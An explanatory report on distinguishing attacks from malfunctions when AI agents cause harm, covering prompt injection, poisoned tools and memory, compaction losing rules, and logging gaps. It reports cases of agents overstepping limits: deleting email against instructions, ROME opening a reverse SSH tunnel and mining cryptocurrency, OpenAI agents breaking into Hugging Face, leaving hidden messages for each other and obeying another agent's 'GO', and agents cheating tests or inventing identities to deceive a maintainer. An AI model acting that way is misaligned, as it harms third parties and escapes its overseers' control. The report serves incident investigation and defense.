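# Telling Attack from Malfunction When an AI Agent Causes Harm

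## What can make an AI agent cause harm

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading text, calling tools such as an email client or a payment system, and acting on the results with little or no human approval. Companies use agents to write software, sort mail and pay bills. When an agent pays the wrong account, deletes data or breaks into a computer system, someone has to find out whether an attacker steered it or it malfunctioned on its own.

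In an *attack*, someone deliberately supplies input or uses access to make the agent act against those it serves. A *malfunction* is a harmful action that no attacker caused. *Misuse* is a harmful action that the agent's own user or operator asked for. Although these definitions hardly overlap, an attack and a malfunction can look alike in practice, largely because of how an agent takes in text.

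### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

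All the text that the model gets at one step is its *context*. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the context at step t as

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

where T is the user's task, each A is an earlier action of the agent and each O is what its tools returned. The model then draws its next action at random from a probability distribution that depends on Hₜ. So any email or web page still in the context can affect what the agent does next, and the same context can produce different actions on different runs. The stored record of a run, with its inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and times, is the *trace*; it often has gaps.

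A model can take in only so much text at once. When the context passes a certain length, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it.

### Instructions and data

Harnesses label text by source, but the labels are themselves part of the text the model receives. Codex, for example, gives each item in its starting prompt a role, ranked from system at the top through developer and user to assistant. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the software joins system instructions, user requests and tool outputs into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), separated only by special markers.

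In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases queried in SQL. A database engine can separate a query from the data in it, and programmers use that separation to stop attackers from slipping in commands through web forms. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so he doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internals of several models and found that they identify the speaker by a passage's style. A model can therefore treat a command in a web page as the user's if it reads like something the user would write, however it is labelled. Developers now mark untrusted text and train models to give trusted instructions more weight, but *Trustworthy Agentic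 AI* (2026) concludes that these defences reduce the risk without removing it.

Having the agent ignore outside text is not a solution. He and colleagues point out that in ordinary work this text supplies evidence and details, such as a date or an account number. An invoice can rightly influence how a payment is made without having the authority to order it.

### The candidate causes

The simplest cause is misuse, in which the agent does what its user wants and the user intends harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's Claude model for spying in September 2025. Such cases are no longer rare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven fields, including scams and surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and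 August 2026.

*Prompt injection* is text written so that an agent treats it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker sends the text to the agent. In one case from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, a user of the social network X used a message in Morse code to get a cryptocurrency payment out of the chatbot Grok. In indirect injection, the text is in something the agent reads during a task. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

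An injection can cause harm without changing which tools the agent calls. He et al. distinguish attacks that require an extra tool call, such as a money transfer during an email-summary task, from attacks that only change an argument of a call the agent would have made anyway. If an attacker swaps the account number in a payment that was due, the list of tools called looks normal.

A *poisoned tool output* is a false or manipulated result from a tool, and it may contain no instruction. For example, an intruder could replace a supplier's account number in a database with their own, and the agent would retrieve it when it looked up the supplier. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that this works even on an agent that never mistakes data for a command, because an agent has to read data to make decisions. Poisoned memory can cause harm after a delay. Many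 agents keep notes from one session to the next, and Chen (2026) notes in *Governance Decay* that attackers can corrupt the systems that manage these notes. A false note written in March, saying that a certain firm's invoices need no approval, could cost money in June.

The other causes don't require an attacker. *Sapien* (2026) mentions a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails, apparently as a workaround.

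*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a run, without anyone steering it. A trading agent told to maximise profit might shift its money, quarter by quarter, into low-emission companies. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models in that scenario. All but the oldest kept to the goal for 30 steps, even though messages in the simulation pressed them to abandon it. When newer models took over a run in which the oldest had already drifted, several continued the drift. The models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones may do better, but the risk exists wherever one model continues from another's history.

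A model can learn to cheat during training, when developers reward it for passing tests and it finds ways to pass them without doing the work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. Agents can cheat without having forgotten the rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents started to cheat on programming tasks before the first compaction, while the rules against it were still in their context.

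Software and serving faults lie in the code around the model or in the machines that run it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages.

An agent can also cause harm because its instructions are ambiguous or wrong. "Clear the old invoices" could mean pay them or delete them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests of agents' hacking skills, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that agents took unauthorized actions in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to approve its code. Some of the prompts were faulty, but that only partly explains the behavior, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

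### When a rule drops out of the summary

An agent can also lose a clear instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had an agent go through her inbox using OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. According to her post, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails.

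Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted Yue's whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempted deletion that Yue ended by stopping the agent on its host computer. The cause is also not fully explained. Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and Windows Central, in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, quotes her as saying that she may have missed something and had not worked that part out.

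Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt the case with an open-weight model and ran it 100 times. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. But the summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and in most of them the agent made no unapproved deletions. When the researchers repeated the rule straight after compaction, 13 sessions still ended in unapproved deletions. A missing rule makes this kind of harm more likely, but an investigator who finds one has found only a possible cause.

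Chen's tests on seven models support the same conclusion. No model broke a rule that was in its full context, but after compaction the violation rate was 30 percent. Compaction increased violations of organisation-specific rules, such as a spending limit, far more than violations of general norms, such as keeping customers' social security numbers private, which models tend to respect without being told.

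It is much less clear how often rules are lost in the first place. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, only 17 percent of rules survived summarising. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81 percent survived, although instructions about what not to touch were lost about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The studies used different summarising models, and Wang and colleagues stated most of their rules only once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, so neither rate can be assumed to hold for a particular agent.

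An attacker can also cause a rule to be lost during compaction. Chen planted text in the material to be compacted that told the summarising model to leave the rule out. One model that had never broken a rule after ordinary compaction then did so 22 percent of the time. A missing rule may therefore be the result of an attack.

### Four separate questions

When an AI agent causes harm, it helps to ask separately which system acted, what caused the action, whether anyone had authorised it, and whether any person intended the harm. Descriptions such as "the agent was hacked" and "the AI went rogue" combine answers to several of these questions.

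CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that, in the Grok payment, Grok translated the Morse code into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, an automated trading bot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens, worth 150,000 to 200,000 dollars according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankrbot made the transfer, but the apparent cause was a message sent to Grok. That message has since been deleted, and CryptoSlate could not check it. Bankrbot's technical permission to move the tokens did not mean that the owner had approved this transfer. The person who sent the message to Grok presumably intended the whole sequence.

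In Yue's case nobody intended harm, and an explicit instruction forbade the deletions. Authorisation was less clear in the AISI tests. Nobody had told the agent to invent identities, but AISI says nobody had specifically told it to avoid deceiving people either. Knowing whether someone intended harm does not establish what caused it, though. A malicious email can be in the agent's context and have no effect, while a software fault causes the money to be sent.

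### An invented example: the supplier's new bank account

Suppose a company has an agent that handles its accounts. At the start of the run, the agent receives a rule to confirm any change in a supplier's bank details by telephone. The inbox contains an email with new bank details for one supplier. The harness compacts the context once, and the summary leaves out the telephone rule. After 62 tool calls, the agent pays 48,000 euros to the new account without anyone having telephoned to confirm the change.

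At least three histories fit these facts.

| | Who wrote the email | What the agent would have done with the rule in its context |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A fraudster | Paid anyway |
| Malfunction | The supplier | Telephoned, and found the mistake |
| Mixed cause | A fraudster | Telephoned, and uncovered the fraud |

In the malfunction, a clerk at the supplier carelessly failed to make clear that the new account belonged to a sister company and was only for that company's invoices. One call would have revealed this. Harm has a *mixed cause* when both an attack and a malfunction were needed to produce it. Here, the forged email succeeded only because the rule was gone.

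The three histories leave almost the same trace, with the same email, summary and payment, and the facts that distinguish them lie outside it. An investigator has to ask the supplier and its mail provider who wrote the email. The sender's address may not settle it, since a fraudster could have been writing from the supplier's real mailbox. The investigator can only estimate what the agent would have done with the rule in place, for instance with a *counterfactual re-run*, which restarts the agent from a restored earlier state with one thing changed. If the agent read the email before the compaction, hidden text in the email could also have caused the rule to be removed. If the available evidence is not enough to tell attack from malfunction, the finding is *undetermined*.

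The company needs to know whether the harm came from an attack or a malfunction because the repairs differ. After an attack, it has to close the route the fraudster used and look for other victims, starting with the supplier's other customers, who may have received the same email. After a malfunction, it has to change the agent or its permissions, perhaps by storing the telephone rule where compaction cannot remove it or by no longer letting the agent pay new accounts on its own. A company that wrongly blames a fraudster may spend weeks looking for one while the agent makes the same mistake with the next supplier, while one that wrongly blames the agent will restore the rule but leave the fraudster in the supplier's mailbox. The incident report form may also be a poor fit for a malfunction, since security taxonomies often assume there was an attacker.

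## The first response, and two malfunctions first taken for outside attacks

The right repair depends on the cause, but a responder has to act before anyone knows it. In the first hours, the responder may have only an alert from a monitoring tool or a call from a supplier who hasn't been paid. The first steps therefore have to make sense whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction: stopping the harm, keeping the evidence, and writing down the rival explanations before choosing one.

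In two well-documented cases, the first explanation was wrong. When ROME, an agent model that Alibaba was training, caused trouble on the company's servers, its engineers suspected misconfigured network controls or an intruder. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in by an unknown attacker. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which were looking for the answers to a test.

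### Acting before the cause is known

In the example of the supplier's new bank account, the company should suspend the agent's power to pay and ask its bank to recall the 48,000 euros. Both steps help whether a fraudster or a careless clerk wrote the email. Blocking the sender's address would help only if a fraudster wrote it.

Deciding whether to stop anything at all is often harder, since an alert may be a false alarm. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident sets out a new rule for this. The most severe alerts about OpenAI's agents now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they should pause the activity. They do not have to decide first whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction.

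A slow response can give agents time to do more harm. On 19 July 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about agents that OpenAI was testing, and staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys and took full control of a machine outside their test environment.

Cleaning up after an incident can destroy evidence. Two weeks before that alert, the same kind of test had knocked out Artifactory, a server from which OpenAI's agents could install software packages. Responders found signs of a break-in, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the server then wiped notes that the agents had been leaving for one another, so it was important that responders had preserved the old storage.

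Hugging Face faced a similar choice on a larger scale. According to SANS's *SEC536*, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because the intruders had scattered test code that responders could not distinguish from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the code was harmless, and that the team rebuilt a system whenever it could not tell the difference. Rebuilding was a sound way to contain the intrusion, because a clean machine is safe whatever was on the old one. But unless someone copies the disk first, investigators cannot later find out what the code was.

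Writing down the possible explanations also helps because people who have settled on an intruder tend to look for signs of one. Next to each explanation, a responder can note what the records should show if it is true. The list should include an ordinary break-in that never involved the agent and a malfunction of the company's own agent. Since July 2026, it should also include a malfunction of somebody else's agent.

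### ROME and the firewall alerts

Alibaba's team trained the model ROME by reinforcement learning. ROME attempted tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could run code. A program scored the attempts, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that presents the model, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining.

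The team at first treated this as a conventional security incident. It suspected either misconfigured egress controls (the rules on what traffic may leave a network) or a compromise from outside. Both guesses were reasonable, since intruders often use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and the sandboxes depended on egress rules that someone could have set wrongly. But a wrong rule would explain only how the traffic got out, not what sent it.

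The violations then recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. So the team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system telemetry and training traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model logs for those episodes recorded the agent making the calls that led to the traffic. The task prompts had not asked for these calls, and the tasks did not require them.

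The comparison was convincing because the rival explanations predict different records. The paper does not set them out side by side, but they would look roughly like this:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| An intruder on the servers | Traffic that continues when the agent is idle, from programs the agent did not start |
| A fault in the surrounding software | Traffic tied to a machine or a schedule, whatever the agent is doing |
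| The agent | Traffic only during episodes with tool calls, and matching commands in the trace |

An agent on a busy training cluster is nearly always running something, so one alert that coincides with a tool call is weak evidence that the agent caused it. Chance is a much less likely explanation when many alerts coincide with tool calls and the log shows the commands.

The match identifies the system that acted, but it is weaker evidence that no outsider had influenced the agent. In the most striking episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an external address, a connection made from inside a network that lets an outside computer get back in past the firewall. The agent also diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining. The team does not identify who owned the machine at the other end of the tunnel or the account that would receive the mined coins. The task prompts were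 innocent, but the agent could have read a planted instruction elsewhere, for example in a software package's documentation. The team concludes that the behaviour arose spontaneously, as a side effect of reinforcement learning. That is the most likely explanation, but an investigator with access to the same servers would want to trace the external address before ruling out an attack.

### An attacker with an unknown model

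Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion run "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which language model the system used. By the time it published the disclosure, it had closed the route the intruder used, replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

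Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, after a combination of signals stood out. The company then gave a log of more than 17,000 events to AI analysis agents. They reconstructed the timeline, extracted traces that would reveal the intruder elsewhere, worked out which credentials it had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

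Hugging Face had first tried this analysis with leading models that it reached through their developers' commercial services. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

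Hugging Face advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that a team relying on a commercial model should test it on real malicious material in advance. Safeguards are a serious problem for an investigator who has to tell an attack from a malfunction, because they are most likely to block the text that most needs examining.

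Much of Hugging Face's disclosure was right. The company had noticed that the software around the model seemed to be a harness for security research, which was close to the truth. But it wrongly assumed that a hostile person was responsible. It considered whether the model was a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight one without restrictions, and in both cases it referred to an attacker bound by no usage policy. It did not mention the possibility of a developer testing its own model.

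The assumption was natural because, less than a year earlier, Anthropic had described a state-sponsored group that used Claude to run intrusions for spying. But a log can show that software carried out every step without showing whether a person wanted it to. The word "decoy" also implies an intention to mislead. Forlini reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, so some of the supposed decoys may have been failed attempts or leftover test code.

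### Matching the two companies' records

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. At that point it saw itself as a possible victim. (A timeline by Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which he drew from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, puts this contact on 16 July.)

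The alert of 19 July concerned unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory. OpenAI's staff traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working exploit. Nothing yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. The activity was separate from the break-in, which had ended on 13 July, and OpenAI discovered the break-in only because its agents had caused this second incident.

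Responders made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. The agents had been storing data and tools in a user's account at an outside company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. Responders saved the account's files and removed them from public view. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had found that they were stolen. That investigation had also found the Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

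These matches were not equally strong. The login for the Organization 1 account had been in a public archive of leaked data, so two unrelated thieves could both have had it. The name of OpenAI's own server is much harder to explain by coincidence. Together, the matches established that the two companies were investigating the same incident and that it had passed through OpenAI's systems. But all three would also have turned up if an outside intruder had taken over that server and attacked Hugging Face from it. Determining whether a person had directed the incident required the records of the test runs, which contain the agents' assignments, tool calls and written reasoning.

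On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during the test. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability, and it described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. The models had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. By OpenAI's later count, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had also changed its view of the culprit, titling its 27 July technical account *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

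SANS Internet Storm Center accepted that there had been no external adversary, but advised scepticism because the account was preliminary and came from the company responsible. It added that such a disclosure can advertise a powerful model. This warning was fair at the time, but the evidence was stronger by 26 August, when OpenAI published its full report. The security company CrowdStrike had helped to validate the key findings, and METR and Redwood Research, which examined the models' behaviour without payment, published a separate report that day.

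In both the ROME and Hugging Face cases, combining records held by different people revealed the cause. Alibaba could do this internally because it had both the firewall alerts and the training traces. In the other case, Hugging Face had the record of what the intruder did on its servers, while OpenAI had the record of what its agents had been told to do. The companies were in contact about OpenAI's data from 17 July. If Hugging Face had also sent the hostnames in its logs that day, OpenAI might have recognised its own server three days sooner.

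### The warnings at OpenAI before the break-in

OpenAI's August report also shows that its staff had misread earlier signs of the same behaviour. In May, agents in training discovered that they could leave messages for one another by writing files to Artifactory, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. On 26 May they used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed an agent both leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. But OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July response did not recognise the significance of the messages.

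On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain that advice in its report. One possible reason is that scanning a network looks like ordinary work for an agent in a hacking test, so staff may have misjudged the activity even though they knew its source.

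After the outage of early July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They blocked the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the server's developer and revoked a login that many test runs shared. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet by another route, and later that day they had a new message board. Three days later, they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

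The repair was a good one for a software vulnerability, but the agents were also part of the problem. According to OpenAI's report, the model mainly responsible had been in training while the first message board and the internet access existed. The repair did not change the agents, so they responded to the closed hole by looking for another.

The date of the first sign has been hard to settle. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported researchers' findings that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI's report lists uses of exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May but says there is no evidence connecting them to the July break-in. An investigator who starts the timeline at the first serious alert would leave out behaviour of this kind.

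### An intrusion to the victim, a malfunction to the operator

For Hugging Face the event was still an intrusion after OpenAI's announcement. Software had entered its systems without permission, taken credentials and copied private data. Hugging Face would have had to replace the credentials and rebuild the machines whoever was responsible. For OpenAI the same event was a malfunction, because its agents had done something harmful that nobody had asked for and no attacker had caused. The two descriptions are compatible because the first is about what happened to Hugging Face's servers and the second is about why OpenAI's agents did it.

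The victim is also in a worse position to discover the cause, because it sees what the agent does on its systems but not the instructions or the rest of the context. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who wrote its technical account, pointed out that the agent had run every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that it "wasn't trying to break things", Forlini reports, but a careful human intruder might do the same. iTnews also reports that the agents tried to solve the test through Hugging Face's own infrastructure, a clumsy route that a human would not have taken. This suggests that no human chose the route, but a human could still have sent the agents.

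A victim's first report therefore has to separate what the victim observed from what it infers. Hugging Face could say with confidence that an agent had broken in and that it did not know which model was involved. It did not yet know whether anyone had intended the break-in, and its report could have left that question open.

The answer may also matter in law. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins notes that the law on hacking by AI is unclear and that the offence is knowingly hacking a website. He suggests that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported what looked like a crime to law enforcement, but it could not tell from its logs what anyone at OpenAI knew.

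OpenAI had a related difficulty internally. It notes in its report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. This makes the behaviour hard to classify later, and it also matters in the first hours, because the category can decide which team is called. A security team may look for the security hole and close it, as OpenAI's did on 5 July, while the people who study model behaviour may not hear about it. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part in such a response and who can stop a run.

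### The dispute over "rogue"

Early headlines, such as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, used the word "rogue", which suggests rebellion. The same magazine soon questioned the term in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told the magazine, adding that the agent's way out had been to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI had intended, but not if it meant a model developing malicious goals. He said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

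The two men disagreed about whether the agent's assignment explained what it did, though neither claimed that it had turned malicious. Both spoke in July, before OpenAI had published any of the agents' reasoning. The passages OpenAI released in August support Hobbhahn's view. One agent, about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, wrote that its task was to exploit the assigned target, not Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

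The message that the agent obeyed came from another agent in the same tests, and no person had planted it, so it was part of the malfunction. To an investigator, this would still look much like a prompt injection, because the agent obeyed a source with no authority over it. Some other agents read the same message board, described what they saw as unethical or as plain hacking, and refused to join in.

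## Securing the record and knowing its gaps

Alibaba and OpenAI could trace the harm to their own agents because they had kept training traces and test transcripts. A company that only uses an agent often has much less. Its log may show that the agent opened an email and then made a payment, but not the email's text. Such a log is enough to establish which system acted but is little help in explaining why, because identifying an injected instruction, a false tool result or a lost rule requires the text the agent was given.

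### What to keep

An investigator should copy the following items before anyone resets or repairs the agent.

| Item | What nobody can test without it |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step | Whether the agent still had a rule, or had already received an attacker's text, when it acted |
| Retrieved documents as they read at the time | Whether a page or file contained an injection that someone has since removed |
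| Tool arguments and results | Whether the agent changed a detail such as an account number, or a tool returned false data |
| Memory contents, with the date and origin of each note | Whether someone planted a false note in an earlier session |
| Compaction summaries and the text they replaced | Whether an instruction dropped out, and whether hidden text caused the loss |
| Model version and sampling settings | Whether a model update introduced the fault, and how often the same context leads to the same action |
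| Permissions, and changes to them | Whether someone widened the agent's access before the harm |
| Messages between agents | Whether the order came from another agent |

The context has to be the text that the harness sent to the model. Separate copies of the emails and instructions are a poor substitute because the harness may have cut a long email short or left out an instruction, and the copies would not show this. The harness's version and error logs belong with the context because a software fault is hard to find without them.

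The record of a tool's use needs more than the tool's arguments and results. Ezell and colleagues recommend also keeping the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If an intruder altered a supplier's record before the agent looked it up, only an earlier copy of that record or the database's own history will show the change.

### Linking causes to evidence

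The framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* helps an investigator decide which records a particular suspicion calls for. Ezell and colleagues borrowed from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where an accident is the end of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three types:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the feedback and learning methods used in training, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness.
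- Contextual factors are conditions of the particular task, namely how the user defined it, which tools the agent had and what information it found.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice wrongly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

One incident can involve all three. In the example of the supplier's new bank account, the compaction step that dropped the telephone rule is a system factor, the misleading email is a contextual factor, and paying on too little information is a cognitive error.

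The framework links each type to the evidence that can reveal it. User prompts, outside content and information about tools help identify contextual factors. Harness logs, system documentation and records of changes to the model or its software help identify system factors. An investigator needs timestamped records of the agent's reasoning, responses and actions to find a cognitive error. Random seeds, the temperature setting (which controls how random the model's choices are) and access to the model itself are mainly useful for reconstructing the incident.

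Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The contextual factor is clear from public accounts, but it is unclear whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as foreign and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to determine which happened, though stated reasoning does not always match what produced an action.

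The framework has no category for intent. It puts prompt injections under "information", along with outdated web pages and pages behind a paywall, so a fraudster's email and a clerk's careless one could fall in the same category. That is reasonable for a scheme meant to guide repairs, but an investigator must still find out from other sources who wrote the text.

### Logs that leave out the text

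OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data from running software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what a program should record when it calls a language model. The program should record instructions, inputs, outputs, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents only if a developer opts in. Even then, the record of a retrieved document may contain just an identifier and a relevance score, because the conventions require no more. The program should normally record details such as the model's name and temperature. An investigator may therefore have the settings for a re-run but none of the text that the model received or produced.

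The conventions give three reasons for leaving text out: the cost of storage, legal requirements, and the need to control who can see users' data. These are good reasons. If the text were always logged, an agent that handles a company's mail would copy much of it into a monitoring system that many engineers can open. For software in live use, the conventions recommend keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and logging a reference to it. This would suit an investigator well if the store keeps the text as long as the log keeps the reference.

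The defaults do not seem to have changed recently. A notice in OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* directs developers to a new repository. The software vendor TrueFoundry says the version there is still in development and content capture remains opt-in.

According to *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, exports nothing until an administrator sets up a destination. After that, current versions send only metadata unless the administrator also turns on content capture. The metadata includes the name of each tool the agent called and whether the user approved the action or existing permissions allowed it automatically, which helps show whether anyone authorised it. A shared identifier links everything that followed from one user prompt. But without the text, an investigator cannot tell what the user approved or what the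 agent had read beforehand.

Similarly, the properties Microsoft lists for Copilot audit records include an identifier for each email, file or chat message that Copilot accessed, but no field for its text. A true-or-false field records whether Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection in the item. "False" means only that the detector found nothing, and nobody can check that result without the original item.

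### Activity missing from the audit log

Sometimes even the identifiers are missing. On 4 July 2025, while testing a product for the security company Pistachio, Zack Korman noticed that Copilot could read a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user only had to ask Copilot to summarize the file without linking to it. The gap could also occur by accident, which is how he found it. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

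Microsoft rated the flaw "important". It told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that it did not plan to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) dates his article to 19 August. Because of the flaw, investigators cannot treat an empty Copilot log from before the fix as evidence that Copilot did not access a file. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) counts the gap as an AI incident in its own right.

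The history of an agent's permissions can have gaps too. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in late August and September 2025, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents did not log certain changes to an agent's authentication, sharing, logging or publication. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off the recording of its conversations and published the new version without leaving the expected log entries. Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, but Datadog later found that two of the four types of change were again producing entries only some of the time. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. An investigator who finds no record of a settings change therefore cannot assume that nobody made one.

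A gap in the record can be a documented product limit rather than a flaw. In March 2026 Anthropic stated on a help page that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their staff's use of Claude. It advised customers who needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work. Anthropic has since filled much of this gap. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces transcripts that include prompts, responses and tool activity. This coverage is in beta for enterprise customers and excludes sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Whether a transcript exists can therefore depend on the date of the incident, the customer's plan and the cloud platform used.

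### Records that expire, change or belong to someone else

Even complete records may not last. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. These terms may have changed, but a retention rule like Anthropic's keeps records of detected misuse much longer than records of a malfunction that nobody has noticed.

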